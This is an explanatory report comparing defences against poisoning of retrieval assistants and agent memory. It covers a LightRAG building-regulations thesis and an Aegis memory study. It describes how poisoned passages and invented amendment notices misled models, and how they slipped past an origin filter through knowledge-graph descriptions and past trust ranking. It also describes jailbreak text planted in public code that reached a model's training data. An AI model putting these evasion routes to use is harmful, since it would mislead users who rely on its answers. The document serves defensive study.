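Two experiments from 2026 compare the approaches within a single system. For the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He tested an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. The assistant used LightRAG, an open-source program that searches both ordinary passages and a knowledge graph. A language model builds the graph from the documents and writes a short description of each item and relationship in it.

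The test had 150 questions, including one about the minimum width of an escape stair. The thesis set out its hypotheses and thresholds before the first attack. With five poisoned passages per question, the answer matched the attacker's value in most repeats for 33 questions. A different attack, designed to exploit the graph, succeeded for 22.

The thesis then tested three defences against the graph attack, in every combination:

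- The origin filter ranked passages using several signals. A passage from a file on the official manifest, with a matching hash, received a trust value of 2, and an untraceable passage received −1.
- The graph check removed relationships that contradicted a table of 145 official values.
- The citation check used a small language model to test whether the cited passages supported each sentence of an answer. If it could not confirm a sentence, the assistant advised the user to consult the original document.

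The attacker had poisoned 72 of the questions and left 78 alone:

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Origin filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Origin filter and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

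The last combination had the lowest attack success rate, but it gave fewer correct answers than no defence at all. The four combinations that included the citation check refused 69 to 80 percent of the poisoned questions. In this batch the check never found a contradiction, and every refusal occurred because it could not confirm a sentence. A better checker might refuse less often but, like the one on the Raspberry Pi, it could also approve false answers that poisoned passages support.

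The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the poisoned passages claimed that a different rule applied, rather than contradicting an official number. An attacker can get past a reference table by leaving its values alone and changing the conditions attached to them.

The origin filter did not change accuracy on clean documents, and the test was precise enough to rule out a loss of more than 4.6 percentage points. A variant of the filter lost 32 points, but checking the origin could not have caused this, because every document in that test was on the manifest and had the same trust value. The loss must have come from the rest of the score. The variant differed in the anomaly score, which penalises passages found by only one search method.

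### Text that got around the origin filter

An origin filter should also reduce the number of correct answers when it excludes a genuine document. To measure this, the thesis added a real amendment from 2026 and 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when the amendment was added and listed on the manifest, and 17 when it was added but not listed, although the filter should then have excluded it.

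The filter had removed the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through descriptions in the knowledge graph. This happened for 14 of the 16 questions where the wording could be traced. LightRAG merges descriptions from several documents when it builds the index and does not record which document each part came from.

Poisoned text got past the origin filter in the same way. In the main test, five of 216 answers still gave the attacker's value with the filter on, and none of the five cited a poisoned passage. In two similar cases from a later batch, the false claim was in the graph descriptions both times. The hospital should therefore check a document's origin before any program indexes or summarises it. A later check would need a record of origin for every description as well as every passage.

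The thesis also tested three invented amendment notices, one changing a stair width from 800 to 900 millimetres. All 18 answers repeated the false amendment, but the scoring still counted many of them as correct because they also mentioned the old value. A filter that looks for odd wording would find little in such a notice, whereas a signed list of current amendments would show that the amendment did not exist.

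These results come from one program, one language model and a small, carefully chosen collection. The full comparison tested the three defences only against the graph attack, so the figures might differ for the ordinary text attack.

### Screening and ranking in an agent's memory

The official documents contained all the answers in the main building-regulations test, so the assistant could ignore everything else. An agent's memory is different, because the only note with the answer may have come from an untrusted source. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compares content screening with provenance ranking in this setting. It tests Aegis, an open-source memory for agents made by Karunanidhi's own company.

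The experiment used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2 percent of the memory and reduced correct answers from 85 to 30 percent.

Aegis screens every note before storing it, and it rejected none of the 360. The screen looks for hidden instructions, and a false number of playlists contains none. It is good at finding such instructions when they are present. With a language model as the last stage, it caught 83 percent of them in a standard test and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. Two widely used detectors flagged 43 percent of those harmless texts. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent alongside the 83 percent, but that rate is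 for a version that has no language model and caught only 62 percent.

Aegis also ranks notes partly by origin:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

The trust value is 0 for an untrusted note and 0.7 for the user's own conversation. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted note ranks higher only when its similarity to the question exceeds the trusted note's by more than

0.7 × w_t / w_s

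With the product's default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, this margin was 0.175. The false notes resembled the questions so closely that they had an advantage of 0.32, and the ranking made no significant difference. Karunanidhi then tried w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544, and added two tests in which some untrusted notes were honest:

| Untrusted notes in the memory | Correct answers without trust ranking | Correct answers with the higher trust weight |
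|---|---|---|
| False notes only | 30% | 48% |
| False notes and honest notes that no question needs | 32% | 70% |
| Honest notes that contain the answers, with no attack | 86% | 4% |

In the last test, none of the notes with the answers reached the model. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is safer than a false answer but makes the memory almost useless. The 70 percent in the middle row is probably too favourable, since the ranking also removed honest notes that could only have distracted the model.

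The higher weight hurt honest untrusted notes more than false ones. In the first test, false notes still made up 8.8 percent of the retrieved text, and in the other two, no honest untrusted notes remained. The attacker had worded the false notes to match the questions, which honest speakers had no reason to do.

Karunanidhi argues from this formula that no weight would work, because one large enough to stop a careful attacker would also exclude honest untrusted notes. The experiment measured only two weights, so it does not fully test this claim. The proposed alternative is to limit the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources. This would keep some honest notes but also leave room for false ones, and nobody has yet tested it in Aegis. The system would still need a rule such as Louck's gate to stop an agent from acting on those notes.

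### Which defences work against which harm

The table compares these methods for the five sources of harm. Agreement among documents applies to retrieval, and certified voting applies to training.

| Defence | File altered in transit or storage | Anonymous contributor | Registered user | Compromised publisher or insider | Honest mistake | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, a trust list and a trust gate | Stops it | Stops it if the system refuses unknown sources | Limits what the user's notes can do | Little protection until someone revokes the key | No protection | Milliseconds per check, key management, loss of useful unsigned material |
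| Text filters and anomaly scores | Miss a changed number | Catch crude attacks | Catch crude attacks | Catch crude attacks | Little protection | Microseconds to many seconds, false alarms |
| Check against a reference | Catches claims it covers | Catches claims it covers | Catches claims it covers | Catches claims it covers | Catches claims it covers | Upkeep of the reference, rejection of true updates |
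| Agreement among documents | Works if most passages are intact | Works if poison is a minority | Works if poison is a minority | Works if other publishers cover the subject | Works if other publishers are right | About twice the answering time, loss of new facts |
| Certified voting | Works up to a set number of examples | Works up to a set number of examples | Works up to a set number of examples | Fails if the publisher supplies too many examples | Outvotes isolated mistakes | Many model runs per answer, loss of rare facts |

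Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe in *AI Integrity* how an anonymous contribution reached a commercial model. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1's training data included the text, which let users get around the model's safety rules. A strict list of trusted sources could have kept the text out, but it could also have excluded much of the public code that makes such a model useful. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using filters for poisoned data together with auditable records of where data came from. They also call for secure infrastructure, tests of the finished model and monitoring during use. They consider all of these methods underdeveloped.

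Combining defences helps most when they use different information. A second filter for odd wording adds little if the attacker writes fluent text. A reference check adds much more to a signature check. If a thief signs a notice for 400 milligrams, the hospital's reference still lists 40, so a pharmacist who sees the conflict knows to telephone the regulator. When the limit really changes, the signature gives the pharmacist a reason to update the reference.

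Records of origin can also make agreement among documents harder to fake. An attacker who writes six of the ten retrieved passages controls the majority. If the system accepts only one passage from each publisher, the attacker has to control six publishers, provided that the hospital tells publishers apart by owner and not by signing key.

The same idea could strengthen certified voting. If the hospital puts all of a publisher's documents in one shard, a compromised publisher can change only one vote, however many documents it supplies. With 21 publishers, each in its own shard, and a unanimous vote, the formula guarantees the result even if ten publishers are compromised. Ghitu and Wicker did not test this arrangement, and it would help only with subjects that most publishers cover.

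Some combinations of checks do harm. In the building-regulations experiment, adding the citation check to the origin filter stopped the last few successful attacks but cut the share of poisoned questions answered correctly from 86 to 19 percent. Before adding another check, the hospital should test it together with its existing ones on both poisoned and ordinary questions, and count refusals and correct answers as well as successful attacks.
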